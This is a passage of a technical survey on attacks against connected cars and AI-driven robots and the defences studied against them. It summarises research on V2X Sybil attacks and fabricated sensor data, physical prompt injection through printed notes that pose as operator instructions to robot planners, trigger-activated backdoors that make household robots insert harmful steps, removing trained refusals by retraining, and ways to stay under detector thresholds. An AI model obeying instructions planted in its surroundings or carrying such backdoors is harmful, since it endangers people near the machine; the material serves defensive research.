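A single car can fake a traffic jam by sending messages under many identities, which researchers call a Sybil attack. The short-lived certificates make this easier. A car with 20 certificates for the same week should use one at a time, but an owner who controls the unit's software might use all 20 at once. The certificates are designed to look unrelated, so the messages would appear to come from 20 enrolled cars.

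The false cars could make navigation systems send traffic elsewhere or make a traffic light give one road more green time. They could also confirm each other's false reports, which defeats a receiver that accepts whatever most of its neighbours report. Medam notes that to counter this attack, receivers need to examine the radio signal as well as check certificates. Twenty cars on different parts of a road should produce signals with different strengths and directions, while signals from one transmitter look alike. Cameras can also help, because it is hard to fake a traffic jam where other cars can see the road.

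An authority could issue each car fewer certificates that are valid at the same time. With only one valid certificate each week, a car could pose as only one vehicle, but anyone with roadside receivers could follow it all week.

### Fabricated objects in shared sensor data

In collaborative perception, cars share what their sensors detect as well as their own position and speed, so one car can learn of a pedestrian that only another car has in view. A dishonest participant can send false reports about anything around it, including other people's cars.

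Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, tested this in simulated traffic with three to five connected cars, one of them under the attacker's control. In 300 scenes for each attack, the attacker tried to add a ghost car or hide a real one within 30 metres of the victim. The success rates depended on what the cars shared:

| Shared data | Ghost car added | Real car hidden |
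| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Partly processed data from a neural network | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Lists of detected objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

Hiding a car almost never worked when the cars shared lists of objects, because leaving a car off one list doesn't remove it from the others. When cars combine less-processed data, false data can change how the victim's software interprets genuine data from other cars. A maker worried mainly about hidden objects might therefore prefer lists, although they contain less detail. The ghosts were somewhat less precise than the table suggests, because the researchers counted any overlap with the intended position as a success.

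They also recorded data from three real cars at a test site and replayed the scenes with false data added. In one scene, a ghost appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds and made the Apollo driving software stop during a right turn. In another, the attack hid an approaching car for the first 45 of 50 frames. The software detected it too late and reported a collision. No real cars crashed, because the attacks took place only in the replayed data.

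As a defence, Zhang, Jin and colleagues proposed that each car share a map of the areas it observes to be free or occupied. If one car reports a vehicle where another sees empty road, the receiver raises an alarm. They report in the paper's summary that this detected 91.5% of attacks, but their detailed results show 81% to 84% for the four attacks on the less processed data. The method needs at least one honest car that can see the disputed area. It can also detect a conflict without showing which car sent the false data, especially if honest cars are in the minority.

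Slightly false position reports are harder to detect because the defence has to ignore small conflicts, which honest cars also cause through position errors. With a threshold of 2.7 square metres, it would detect a ghost car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, which covers 7.2 square metres. Shifting the reported position of a real car of that size half a metre sideways creates a conflict of only 4 × 0.5 = 2 square metres, which is below the threshold.

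*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studied whether small false shifts in a vehicle's reported position can affect driving. A car sending false data could shift the reported position of a nearby vehicle by at most half a metre per frame. The receiving car's tracking software accumulated an error of about 1.4 metres, which led its prediction software to an average path error of roughly 3 to 5 metres. The software could then wrongly predict that the other vehicle would enter the receiving car's lane.

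In simulated traffic, the predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim, close enough to trigger emergency braking, in 19% to 50% of cases. In data recorded from real vehicles, this happened in only 7% to 11% of cases. Distance probably explains part of the difference. Without an attack, the vehicles were predicted to pass about 7 metres apart in the real recordings and 4.6 metres apart in the simulation. The lower figures are therefore a better guide to ordinary traffic than the headline figure of "up to 50%", but they come from only 45 scenes.

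In further tests, where the simulated car acted on the false data, it braked needlessly in 9 of 12 cases. When the false data made an approaching vehicle seem further away, the risk of a collision rose in 4 of 10 cases. These samples are too small to give precise rates, but they show that false data can affect braking.

The occupancy maps detected only 5% to 13% of these small shifts. Zhang, Zhang and Mao proposed a defence that examines only the objects that could affect the car's next decision, and compares the data each sender supplied about them. It detected 58% to 84% of the attacks in simulation and about half in the real recordings. At the threshold used, it also flagged 5% of unaltered cases, which would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average if a car checked one object ten times a second. The full design makes fewer checks by first looking for disagreements with the car's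 own sensors. Even so, one alarm might justify ignoring a sender briefly but not expelling it from the system.

### Identifying and expelling a liar

Misbehaviour detection starts in the receiving car, which checks whether messages are plausible and compares them with its own sensor readings. The car can ignore a suspicious sender immediately and later report it to an authority, with the signed messages as evidence. If the authority finds the evidence convincing, it withdraws the sender's certificates so that other cars ignore its messages too.

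A car has to decide quickly how to handle a message. Medam proposes giving it 10 milliseconds to accept the message, drop it, set it aside or pass it to a roadside unit, which would have up to 50 milliseconds to compare it with observations from other vehicles. At 25 metres per second, a car covers 1.5 metres in the full 60 milliseconds. Uncertain messages would go to the roadside unit because dropping a genuine emergency warning could also cause a crash. Nobody has tested the design, and it helps only where there is a roadside unit.

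Withdrawing certificates conflicts with privacy. The authority must find out which car used a short-lived certificate and which other certificates that car holds, but the system is partly designed to hide this. The US design divides the necessary records among several organisations, so that none can track a driver alone. They combine their records only to investigate misbehaviour. This protects drivers from a curious employee, but it slows investigations, and drivers have to trust that the organisations won't cooperate for other reasons.

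Other cars then need to be notified of the withdrawal. *Zero Trust-based Decentralized Identity Management System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yousseef, Satam and colleagues, 2025) describes the lists of withdrawn certificates as slow to distribute and demanding on bandwidth. Europe's system doesn't use such lists for short-lived certificates and instead stops issuing new certificates to the car. Those already stored in the car keep working until they expire, which can take up to about three months. Storing fewer certificates would shorten this period but require honest cars to connect more often.

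Yousseef and colleagues propose recording identities and withdrawals on a blockchain, a shared record that no single authority controls. In their simulations, this added less than 0.06 seconds of delay but reduced message reception by 29% on a crowded motorway. It also can't detect false information about the brakes from a properly enrolled car.

Another approach is to compress the list. *SALT-V* (2025) uses a format that needs about 3.6 bytes per withdrawn certificate, so a million entries take 3.6 megabytes, but it wrongly treats about one valid certificate in 1,000 as withdrawn. A car with 20 certificates therefore has about a 2% chance that at least one is wrongly rejected. Other cars would ignore its messages only while it used that certificate.

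A mistaken decision by the authority does more lasting harm. Suppose 100 out of a million cars deliberately send false messages, and the authority's test flags 90% of them but also 0.1% of the other cars. If the authority expelled every flagged car, it would expel 90 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so more than nine in ten expulsions would be mistakes. Requiring a second, independent test with the same accuracy would reduce this to 81 correct expulsions and about one wrongful one. But a faulty satellite receiver could make both tests wrongly flag the same car.

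Someone could also deliberately get an honest car expelled. Accusers can't invent a message from the car, because they can't forge its signature, but they can lie about what their own sensors saw. One might submit a genuine message and falsely claim that the road was empty at the reported position. An owner with 20 certificates could make this look like 20 witnesses. The authority can guard against this by checking whether the reports come from the same car, but that also requires linking the reporters' certificates, which are supposed to stay unlinked. An expelled car can still drive, but nearby cars no longer receive its warnings. Expelling an honest roadside unit would affect everyone who passes it.

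### How much vehicles rely on V2X in 2026

V2X is still rare in most places. *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026) reports that carmakers in China delivered 344,000 new passenger cars with C-V2X, a version based on mobile phone technology, in the first half of 2026, or 4.03% of new cars. Even if 4% of all cars on the road had it, only 0.16% of random pairs of cars could exchange messages. China also has more than 11,000 roadside units. *China C-V2X* (TechInsights, 2026) forecasts that about 25% of vehicles will have the technology by 2030 if the government requires it.

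In Europe, Volkswagen has built 2.3 million cars with its V2X system, according to *It starts with a signal* by CARIAD, the group's software company. That is roughly 1% of the cars in the European Union. Volkswagen Group's *A milestone for greater road safety* reports that Austria has roadside units throughout its motorway network.

The United States is changing the radio technology that roadside units use. Under Federal Communications Commission rules, units that use the older technology, DSRC, must shut down on 14 December 2026, and new units must use C-V2X. A federal plan aims to equip 20% of the National Highway System by 2028, according to LAist's *U.S. presses the reset button on technology that lets cars talk*.

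Most V2X systems in cars today warn the driver, so a false message would usually cause a needless warning or a moment of distraction. Some systems already influence driving slightly. According to Volkswagen, its cars can use V2X data to adjust their acceleration during assisted lane changes on motorways (CompleteCar.ie, *Volkswagen puts two million connected cars on the road*, 2025). Robotaxis such as Waymo's have to detect other traffic with their own sensors because most vehicles around them send no messages. Collaborative perception is still mostly confined to research and trials.

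This reliance is likely to grow. 范 reports that China's developers plan to connect V2X to driving systems in 2027, and that India intends to require it in all new and existing types of motor vehicle, including two-wheelers, from October 2028. Europe's safety ratings may also start to reward V2X. 5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from an industry group that promotes C-V2X, says that the European roadmap for 2029 includes the possibility of adding V2X to tests of systems that intervene in driving. A false message to such a system could slow or brake the car before the driver can judge the message.

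## Corrupted instructions and training data in robots run by AI models

A false V2X message has to follow a fixed format, with values such as a position, a speed or a hazard code, but many newer robots take instructions in ordinary language, so someone may be able to redirect one with a printed note. The AI model that runs the robot can also contain hidden behaviour from its training that an attacker can trigger later.

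### From a request to a movement

A robot with a language-model planner can take a request such as "clear the table" and work out the steps itself. The model receives the request and a camera image or description of the scene. It writes a plan, such as "find the cup, grasp it, put it in the sink", and conventional control software carries out each step. In a survey of security in such robots, Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026) attribute this planning ability to the models' broad knowledge and reasoning.

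Like an end-to-end driving model, a vision-language-action model is a single network that turns camera images and a request directly into movement commands, such as how far to move the gripper and when to close it. It produces no written plan that other software could check before the robot moves.

In both designs, the model receives the request and the observations through the same channel, converts them into one long sequence of numbers, and computes its output from the whole sequence. If the camera image includes a note, the words on it become part of that sequence, and nothing reliably marks the user's request as an instruction and the note as part of the scene. Speech can cause the same problem. If a robot transcribes everything its microphone picks up, a visitor's remark or a line from a television programme may reach the model in the same form as the owner's request. Security researchers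 call an instruction hidden in such material an indirect prompt injection.

These instructions can be written in plain words, unlike the printed patterns that fool detectors. They also give the attacker more choice, because a language model can respond to almost any sentence, while a sign detector can only confuse one sign on its list with another.

### Notes in a robot's workspace

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a note changes a robot's plan. The researchers photographed a table with three coloured baskets, plastic fruit and vegetables, and a printed note, and had three models plan how to put a piece of fruit in the blue basket. They combined 20 notes with three wordings of the command and three table layouts, and ran each combination ten times, for 1,800 trials per model. They set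 the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so these trials amount to about 180 different situations.

Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the note most often, in 29.4% of trials, compared with 27.0% for GPT-4o and 5.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. A neutral note wishing the reader a nice day never changed the plan.

The attack's success depended heavily on the note's wording. Notes that looked like ordinary labels, such as "Default fruit basket", never worked. Notes written as instructions from an operator or safety system worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the command, and on Qwen in 6% to 13%. A more detailed command sometimes made the attack more successful. Notes with a different sorting rule always failed when the command contained no rule, but when it did contain one, they worked in 38% of trials on Gemini, 20% on GPT-4o and 6% on Qwen.

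The models also gave a short explanation of each plan, and 99.9% of the successful attacks came with an explanation that mentioned the note. The success rate is therefore roughly the share of explanations that mentioned the note, multiplied by the share of those cases in which the model followed it:

| Model | Mentioned the note | Followed it when mentioned | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
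| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

The attack usually failed on GPT-4o because the note played no visible part in the model's planning, not because the model rejected the note. This is weak protection, since a more noticeable note might have more effect.

No robot moved in these tests, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. But signs can also redirect moving machines. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested carefully designed signs on models that steer drones and cars. In the most successful tests with a real robotic vehicle, the signs worked more than 87% of the time. Some plainer signs failed, and the driving model correctly stopped for pedestrians.

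One false instruction can also affect several robots. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) simulated a kitchen where one language model chose every robot's actions. Each request to the model contained all the robots' observations, so text that reached one robot could change what the others did. Making a separate request for each robot reduced the problem but did not end it. The researchers inserted the text directly into the observations. A real sign would probably work less often, because a camera might misread it.

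Researchers have also got language-model robots to carry out openly harmful requests.

### Separating orders from surroundings

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simple defences. The table shows how often the models still followed the notes.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
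| Asking the same model separately whether the plan fits the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all text in the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the defences made the models worse at sorting fruit, but this task doesn't require reading. A robot that fetches medicine has to read labels, and one that moves around a building should respond to a "Do not enter" sign.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, gave seven models both misleading instructions and genuine warnings. In their tests with GPT-4o, a defensive filter that removed every instruction from the image stopped all the misleading ones, but it also caused the model to miss all the warnings.

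Their own defence uses three model calls. The first lists the text and symbols in the image. The second compares them with the user's request and decides whether they are a legitimate warning or a distraction. The third makes the plan, following either the warning or the original request. With this defence, misleading instructions succeeded in only 2.46% of cases on average, and most models followed more than 95% of the genuine warnings. GPT-5 followed 97% of them, up from 3.7% without the defence, when it had resisted misleading text mainly by ignoring nearly all text. DeepSeek-VL still followed only 38%.

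These figures are less certain for robots than for other uses, because the main tests consisted of 250 image-editing cases and only 100 robot cases. The researchers also demonstrated the defence on a real robot arm. Without the defence, GPT-4o ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint and moved the toy the warning referred to, whereas the defended system alerted the user. Three calls take longer than one, and the delay matters more in a moving car than in a robot tidying a shelf.

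The defence checks whether a sign is plausible, because the image can't show who put the sign up. A convincing but false "Road closed" sign would probably pass. When the researchers used full knowledge of a model to add nearly invisible noise to its image, the misleading instructions still succeeded in 34% to 56% of cases despite the defence. Compressing the image as a JPEG reduced this to between 3% and 8%. An attacker would already need access to the robot's data to alter the image file.

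A stricter approach would let text in the surroundings restrict a robot but never give it a new task. A false sign could then make the robot stop but not fetch a knife. New tasks would have to come through a channel that verifies the sender, such as the owner's phone. Ordinary software would have to enforce this rule, because the model still mixes orders with observations. In the fruit test, for example, the software could reject any plan that names a basket other than the blue one. Such a check is easy for a precise command but much harder for "tidy the kitchen", which doesn't specify which objects the robot may move or where they belong.

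### Backdoors in robot models

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns during training and that a chosen trigger sets off. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match a large set of examples. If an attacker adds examples that pair a trigger with an unwanted action, the model learns this connection along with its normal task. The trigger can be a word, an object in the camera's view or a rare sequence of the robot's own actions. An attacker can plant a backdoor by supplying poisoned training data or by replacing the finished model file with an altered one.

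Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they rarely contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in one of every million normal requests. The chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 test requests is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

Inspecting the robot's program code doesn't help either, because the connection is stored in the model's weights.

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Binghamton University, examines backdoors in household robots. The robotics conference IROS accepted it for 2026. In the paper's scenario, a large language model runs on a central server, and each robot adds a small file of learned numbers that adapts the model to its work. The attacker corrupts only this file and leaves the model itself unaltered. The attacker must also be able to get the trigger, which activates the backdoor, into a later request.

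The researchers tested seven open models with two trigger words each. When a trigger was present, 97.3% to 100% of the intended harmful steps appeared in the plans. This score gives partial credit, so it is not exactly the share of plans that were harmful from start to finish. Without a trigger, the models scored between 99.4% and 100% on a measure where a higher score means harmful steps appeared less often. In a laboratory demonstration, a real robot asked to serve an apple picked up a toy knife and carried out the "cut hand" step on a toy hand.

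Al Nahian and colleagues also ran ordinary plans for six household tasks in a simulator. For all five models in this test, the average success rate was slightly higher with the backdoor than without it. With Llama-2-7B, for instance, it rose from 68.8% to 70.7%. Success rates on individual tasks changed much more. The same model's success at reading a book fell from 91.4% to 69.9%, while its success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. But a buyer who has only the corrupted version can't make this comparison, and harmless retraining can also make a model better at some tasks and worse at others.

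Backdoors can also affect robots that work from images. Wang and Hu (2024) tested them on 18 real-world tasks with robot arms and four vision-language models. According to VicOne's *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks*, 2025 research found that everyday objects such as a coffee mug can act as triggers for vision-language-action models, with success rates of up to 97%. VicOne, which sells security products, also reports that some of these backdoors survive further training. This is plausible because ordinary training examples don't contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken the model's learned response to it.

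### Checking where a model came from

A robot can check a model file like other software, by verifying the maker's signature before loading it. This stops an outsider from replacing the file. The check has to cover every file that affects the model's behaviour. In the MuTRAP scenario, a signature on the large model would still be valid because the backdoor is in the small file that each robot adds.

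A valid signature on a model doesn't show that its training data was clean. If a supplier delivers poisoned data and the maker trains on it without noticing, the maker will sign a model that contains a backdoor. Makers therefore also need records of where their training data came from and who could change it. If they later discover a poisoned batch, these records can show which models they need to retrain.

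Testers can look for triggers directly. Al Nahian and colleagues measured how often an unrelated word accidentally set off the backdoor. With simpler methods and 10 or 20 triggers, this happened in 40% to 72% of cases, so trying a few unusual words would probably have exposed the backdoor. With MuTRAP, it happened in 1.6% to 2.5% of cases. Even then, 200 requests with unrelated words would have a 96% to 99% chance of exposing the backdoor, if each request were independent. The real chance may be much lower, because a few words might cause most of the accidental activations, and a backdoor with fewer triggers might be set off less often.

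*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) proposes a more systematic way to find backdoors in models that learned by trial and error. It treats the search as a planning problem, exploring many possible sequences to find those that cause harmful behaviour. It also tries to neutralise the backdoor without retraining the model.

Inspecting a model's written reasoning is less reliable than inspecting its commands to a robot, because harmless-looking reasoning is poor evidence that the commands are safe. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) found that backdoors in the reasoning text did not reliably affect the robot's movements, while backdoors that matched the format of the commands did.

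### Checking the plan before the robot moves

A plan checker can stop harmful actions whether they come from a false note, a backdoor or an ordinary mistake. One type uses fixed rules, for example that the stove must never be on while paper is on it. The checker works out the state of the kitchen after each planned step and rejects the plan if any state breaks a rule. It always gives the same answer for the same plan and information, and words on a sign can't override its rules.

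However, it can enforce only the rules it has, and it needs correct information about the surroundings. If the robot's camera misses the paper, the plan passes. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) adds that writing such rules requires expert knowledge and that the rules often don't carry over to new settings. A system called RoboGuard partly avoids this by using a trusted language model to turn general safety principles into specific rules for the robot's surroundings, then checking the plan against those rules with formal logic.

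PROTEA, which comes from several of the researchers behind MuTRAP, uses a language model as the judge instead of fixed rules. It is meant to detect harm that emerges only over several steps. For instance, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, move the cup to a table and later serve coffee in it. No single step after the first looks dangerous. PROTEA works as follows:

1. It removes objects that the plan doesn't involve from the description of the surroundings.
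2. The judge examines the next action, together with the current state of the surroundings and the actions so far.
3. If the judge considers the action harmful, the robot stops.
4. Otherwise, another model call updates the state, and the judge moves on to the next action.

A plan with ten actions thus takes about 20 model calls.

To test the judge, Altaweel and colleagues selected 750 ordinary household plans and created harmful versions by inserting actions from a list of 91 dangerous behaviours. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole plan at once. Recall is the share of harmful plans the judge detects, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

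| Judge | Whole plan: recall | Whole plan: precision | PROTEA: recall | PROTEA: precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these three models, checking each step caused more false alarms without detecting noticeably more harm. The models wrongly flagged a robot for approaching a rubbish bin, switching on a second light or throwing away clean towels. Step-by-step checking did help three other models. When they judged whole plans, Llama 3.3-70B detected 78.7% of the harmful ones, Mixtral-8x22B 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. With PROTEA, they detected substantially more, even when many harmless steps separated the harmful ones. All the models had most trouble with plans to throw away important belongings such as keys, probably because throwing things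 away is often part of tidying.

Precision in a test can make false alarms seem rarer than they would be in a home. If half the test plans were harmful, the figures for Grok-3-mini imply that it wrongly stopped about 7% of safe plans when it read the whole plan and 43% when it used PROTEA. At those rates, a robot given 20 safe plans a day would stop needlessly once or twice a day with the first method and eight or nine times with the second. If only one plan in 10,000 were harmful, even the first method would stop about 730 safe plans for each harmful one it had a chance to catch. Owners who get so many false alarms may start to approve every plan without looking, or switch the checker off.

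The results also assume that the judge is trustworthy and has accurate information about the robot's surroundings. An attacker who corrupts the robot's camera data could mislead both the planner and the judge. Altaweel and colleagues inserted the harmful actions into existing plans, so they did not measure how well PROTEA detects plans from a model with a MuTRAP backdoor.

### Limits on force and speed

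Vision-language-action models produce no written plan for these checkers to examine, but a maker can still limit the robot's movements. The motor controllers can reject any command above a set force or speed, whatever the model outputs. The model must not be able to change these limits, so they should not be stored on a computer it can control.

Speed matters especially because the energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed:

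energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A robot arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms has 5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second, but about 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed. The slower arm is much less likely to injure someone it hits, though it takes four times as long to cover the same distance.

Limits on force and speed can't make every action safe. A force of 20 newtons is gentle when spread over 10 square centimetres of skin, but on a knife edge with a contact area of 0.01 square centimetres it produces 1,000 times as much pressure. The limits also don't stop a robot from serving bleach or throwing away medicine, so they complement plan checks but can't replace them.

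### Owners who retrain the model

An owner may want to remove a robot's restraint, such as its refusal to follow a person or carry a weapon. If the restraint comes only from training, it is stored in the same weights as the robot's other skills. If the model is also open, meaning that anyone can download and change its weights, the owner may be able to train it further until it no longer refuses. Removing a restraint is easier than removing an unknown backdoor, because the owner knows which behaviour to train against.

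Such training doesn't always need a large computer. Al Nahian and colleagues could run each of their language-model experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, on a single graphics card. Retraining a robot model without damaging its other abilities still takes skill, but other owners could install the finished file without that skill.

A signature on the original model file doesn't prevent this. It lets an honest user confirm that a download is genuine, but an owner who wants a different model can ignore it. It protects other people only if the robot refuses to load unsigned files, and if the owner can't get around that check or connect the motors to another computer. A plan checker has the same limits, and an owner could delete it if it is ordinary software on the robot.

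Refusing every unsigned model would also prevent owners from adapting a robot to a disability or studying its flaws. A maker could instead let owners install their own models but keep the force and speed limits in a separate controller that accepts only signed software. Owners could then change what the robot does, but they would have to defeat the controller to exceed those limits.

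## Detecting corrupted data and falling back to a safe state

A plan checker or a speed limit works only if the machine has correct information about its own movement and its surroundings. If an attacker corrupts some of its sensors, the machine may still recover the correct information from the others, but only up to a mathematically proven limit.

### How many false sensors a machine can tolerate

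Suppose a robot on a straight track has three position sensors that make no measurement errors. Two report 10 metres and one reports 14. If at most one sensor is giving a false reading, the robot must be at 10 metres. But if an attacker controls two of the sensors and makes both report 14, a majority vote gives the wrong answer. No other method would do better, because a robot at 14 metres with one false sensor could get the same readings.

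Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) proved a general version of this limit in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*. A machine's state is its position, speed and whatever else describes its motion. The state is observable if the sensor readings, collected over time, fit only one state. They showed that a machine can recover its state despite q corrupted sensors only if the state would remain observable no matter which 2q of its sensors were removed.

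The number is 2q because the attacker can exploit any two states, A and B, that differ in the readings of only 2q sensors. When the machine is in state A, the attacker can make q of those sensors show the readings for B. When it is in state B, the attacker can make the other q show the readings for A. The machine receives identical data in both cases, so it can't tell which state it is in.

Uncorrupted sensors must therefore outnumber corrupted ones. A machine can tolerate at most one corrupted sensor out of three or four, and two out of five or six. Some machines can't tolerate even that many. A car with one satellite receiver and two wheel-speed sensors has three sensors, but only the receiver measures position. If an attacker shifts the satellite position by a constant 5 metres, the shifted position fits the speed readings perfectly. The car could detect the error only if it already had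 its correct starting position.

Detecting an attack requires fewer uncorrupted sensors than recovering the correct value. If two sensors measuring the same position read 10 and 14 metres, at least one is wrong, but it is impossible to tell which from the readings alone.

The proof assumes exact measurements, an accurate linear model of the machine, and an attacker who controls the same sensors throughout. With real sensors, even honest readings differ slightly, so software can't look for two identical values. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) solves this problem for random measurement noise. With three sensors, one of them false, its method runs a separate Kalman filter on each pair. It then checks over time whether the pair's readings differ from the filter's estimate by more than ordinary noise would cause. A pair that passes may still include the false sensor,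 but only if that sensor's readings are so close to the truth that they do little harm on average.

This method takes a lot of computation when there are many sensors, because it needs a filter for every group of sensors that could be the uncorrupted ones. Three sensors with one corrupted require 3 filters, ten with four corrupted require 210, and twenty with nine corrupted require 167,960. The guarantee also applies only over a long enough period, and a car approaching an obstacle may not have that much time.

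Accuracy can fall sharply as the share of false data approaches one half. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) simulated drones that used reference points to correct false satellite positions. The remaining position error was 0.31 metres when 25% of the reference points were false, and 2.27 metres when 50% were. The drones needed outside reference points because false signals that shift every drone by the same amount leave the distances between them unchanged, so the drones can't detect the attack by comparing their positions.

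### Comparing readings with expected motion

A machine can predict its next sensor readings from the commands it sent to its motors and brakes. If a delivery robot is moving at 3 metres per second and brakes at 1 m/s² for half a second, its speed should fall to about 2.5 metres per second. The difference between the predicted and actual readings is called the residual, and a large residual suggests a fault or an attack.

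As *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains, some detectors judge each residual separately while others add them up. The most popular method of adding them up, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), updates a total S after each reading:

new S = max(0, S + residual − allowance)

The allowance covers normal errors, and the detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold.

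Suppose an attacker makes the robot's speed readings 0.5 metres per second too high. A detector that checks each reading separately against a threshold of 1 metre per second never raises an alarm. With an allowance of 0.4 and a threshold of 1, CUSUM's total grows by 0.1 per reading and exceeds the threshold after 11 readings, or about a second at ten readings per second. But if the readings are only 0.4 metres per second too high, the total stays at zero. A robot that calculates its position from those readings would be off by 24 metres after a minute. The gradual GNSS drift described earlier escapes detection in much the same way.

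An attacker can also pause between attacks to keep the total below the threshold. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes this tactic against electricity networks. In the robot's case, nine readings that are 0.5 too high raise the total to 0.9, and three accurate ones then bring it back to zero.

The allowance can't be very small, because no model predicts motion exactly, and a heavier load, worn tyres or a gust of wind also changes how a machine moves. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, notes that attackers can shape false data to resemble the noise the software expects. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker who knows about the monitor can weaken the false signal until it looks nearly normal and still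 influence which robot gets which task.

A model of the machine's own motion also can't reveal a missing pedestrian or a ghost car. To detect these errors, the machine has to compare readings from different sensors or examine how objects behave over time.

### When sensors agree on something false

If the lidar detects a car where the camera shows an empty road, at least one of them is probably wrong. This comparison fails if the attacker makes both sensors detect the same false object. Few researchers have included the comparison in their tests of attacks.

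Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated such an attack on 400 scenes from KITTI, a public dataset of recorded driving. They added a false car to 200 scenes and a false pedestrian to the other 200, each 20 to 40 metres ahead. For each one, they inserted an image into the camera picture and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data. The detection software accepted 342 of the 400 false objects (85.5%) as real, including 88% of the cars and 83% of the pedestrians.

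Khan and Hasan altered the recorded data rather than attacking physical sensors. On a road, an attacker would have to spoof both sensors at almost the same moment, make the false object appear in the same place in both sets of data, and keep the two aligned as the car moved. The 85.5% is therefore the chance that the software accepts a nearly perfect forgery, and it doesn't account for the difficulty of producing one.

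The experiment also doesn't show how much the agreement between the sensors contributed, because Khan and Hasan did not report how often the false lidar points would have succeeded alone. This comparison would have been especially useful because PointPillars, the network that made the final detections, was originally designed for lidar data only.

There are simpler ways to deceive two sensors. Zhang and colleagues describe a specially shaped physical object that neither the camera nor the lidar detected, so the attack requires no timing. In another attack, researchers changed only the lidar data but placed the false points where the lidar would outweigh the camera in the fused result. Defences against such attacks are still rare. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies and found that most examined attacks on a single sensor, and that the field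 lacked defences designed around consistency between sensors.

### Consistency over time

False objects often move erratically or violate physical laws, which software can check for. A car 20 metres ahead blocks the lidar's laser light, so the lidar shouldn't receive echoes from the road directly behind it. If it does, the "car" may be a few false points. Software can also look for objects that flicker, jump sideways or change from a car into a motorcycle.

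These checks miss an attack that produces smooth, plausible motion. They also take time. If a car travelling at 90 km/h waits for an object to appear in five successive frames at ten frames per second, it loses about half a second and travels 12.5 metres. A child who runs out from behind a parked van also appears suddenly, so a car can't safely ignore every object that was absent from earlier frames. It could start to brake gently after one or two frames and brake hard if later frames confirm the object.

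### Random movements that expose a recording

An attacker can pass many consistency checks by recording genuine sensor data and playing it back later. The recorded motion is realistic, and sensors recorded together agree with each other.

A machine can detect replayed sensor data by adding small random changes to its own commands, a method known as physical watermarking. For example, a drone might slightly vary its thrust and check its accelerometer readings for traces of the latest changes, which an old recording wouldn't contain.

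To find these traces, the software multiplies each random change by the acceleration measured just afterwards and averages the results. Suppose the changes are typically 0.05 m/s², while wind and vibration typically add 0.5 m/s². The average should be about 0.05² = 0.0025 for live data and zero for a recording. After N readings, its random error is about

0.05 × 0.5 / √N = 0.025 / √N

With 900 readings, the error is about 0.0008, small enough to tell the two cases apart fairly reliably. Collecting them takes nine seconds at 100 readings per second. Doubling the size of the changes would cut this to just over two seconds, but would make the flight less steady and use more energy.

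Watermarking doesn't detect an attacker who adds a constant error to live readings, because the watermark's traces remain in them. It also fails if the attacker can read the machine's commands and add the expected response to the recording. It doesn't help against an altered sign either, because the camera's images of the sign are live and genuine.

### How often a detector can afford to be wrong

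A car that checks its data ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. Even if one check in a million raises a false alarm, the car will have one about every 28 hours of driving. Someone who drives an hour a day would get roughly one a month. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each drive 14 hours a day would have about 500 a day.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but this lets an attacker introduce larger errors without being detected. The table shows the trade-off for a detector that checks positions ten times a second, assuming the typical error is 1 metre and errors follow a bell curve.

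| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Average time between them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 metres | 1 in 370 checks | 37 seconds |
| 4 metres | 1 in 16,000 checks | 26 minutes |
| 4.9 metres | 1 in a million checks | About 28 hours |

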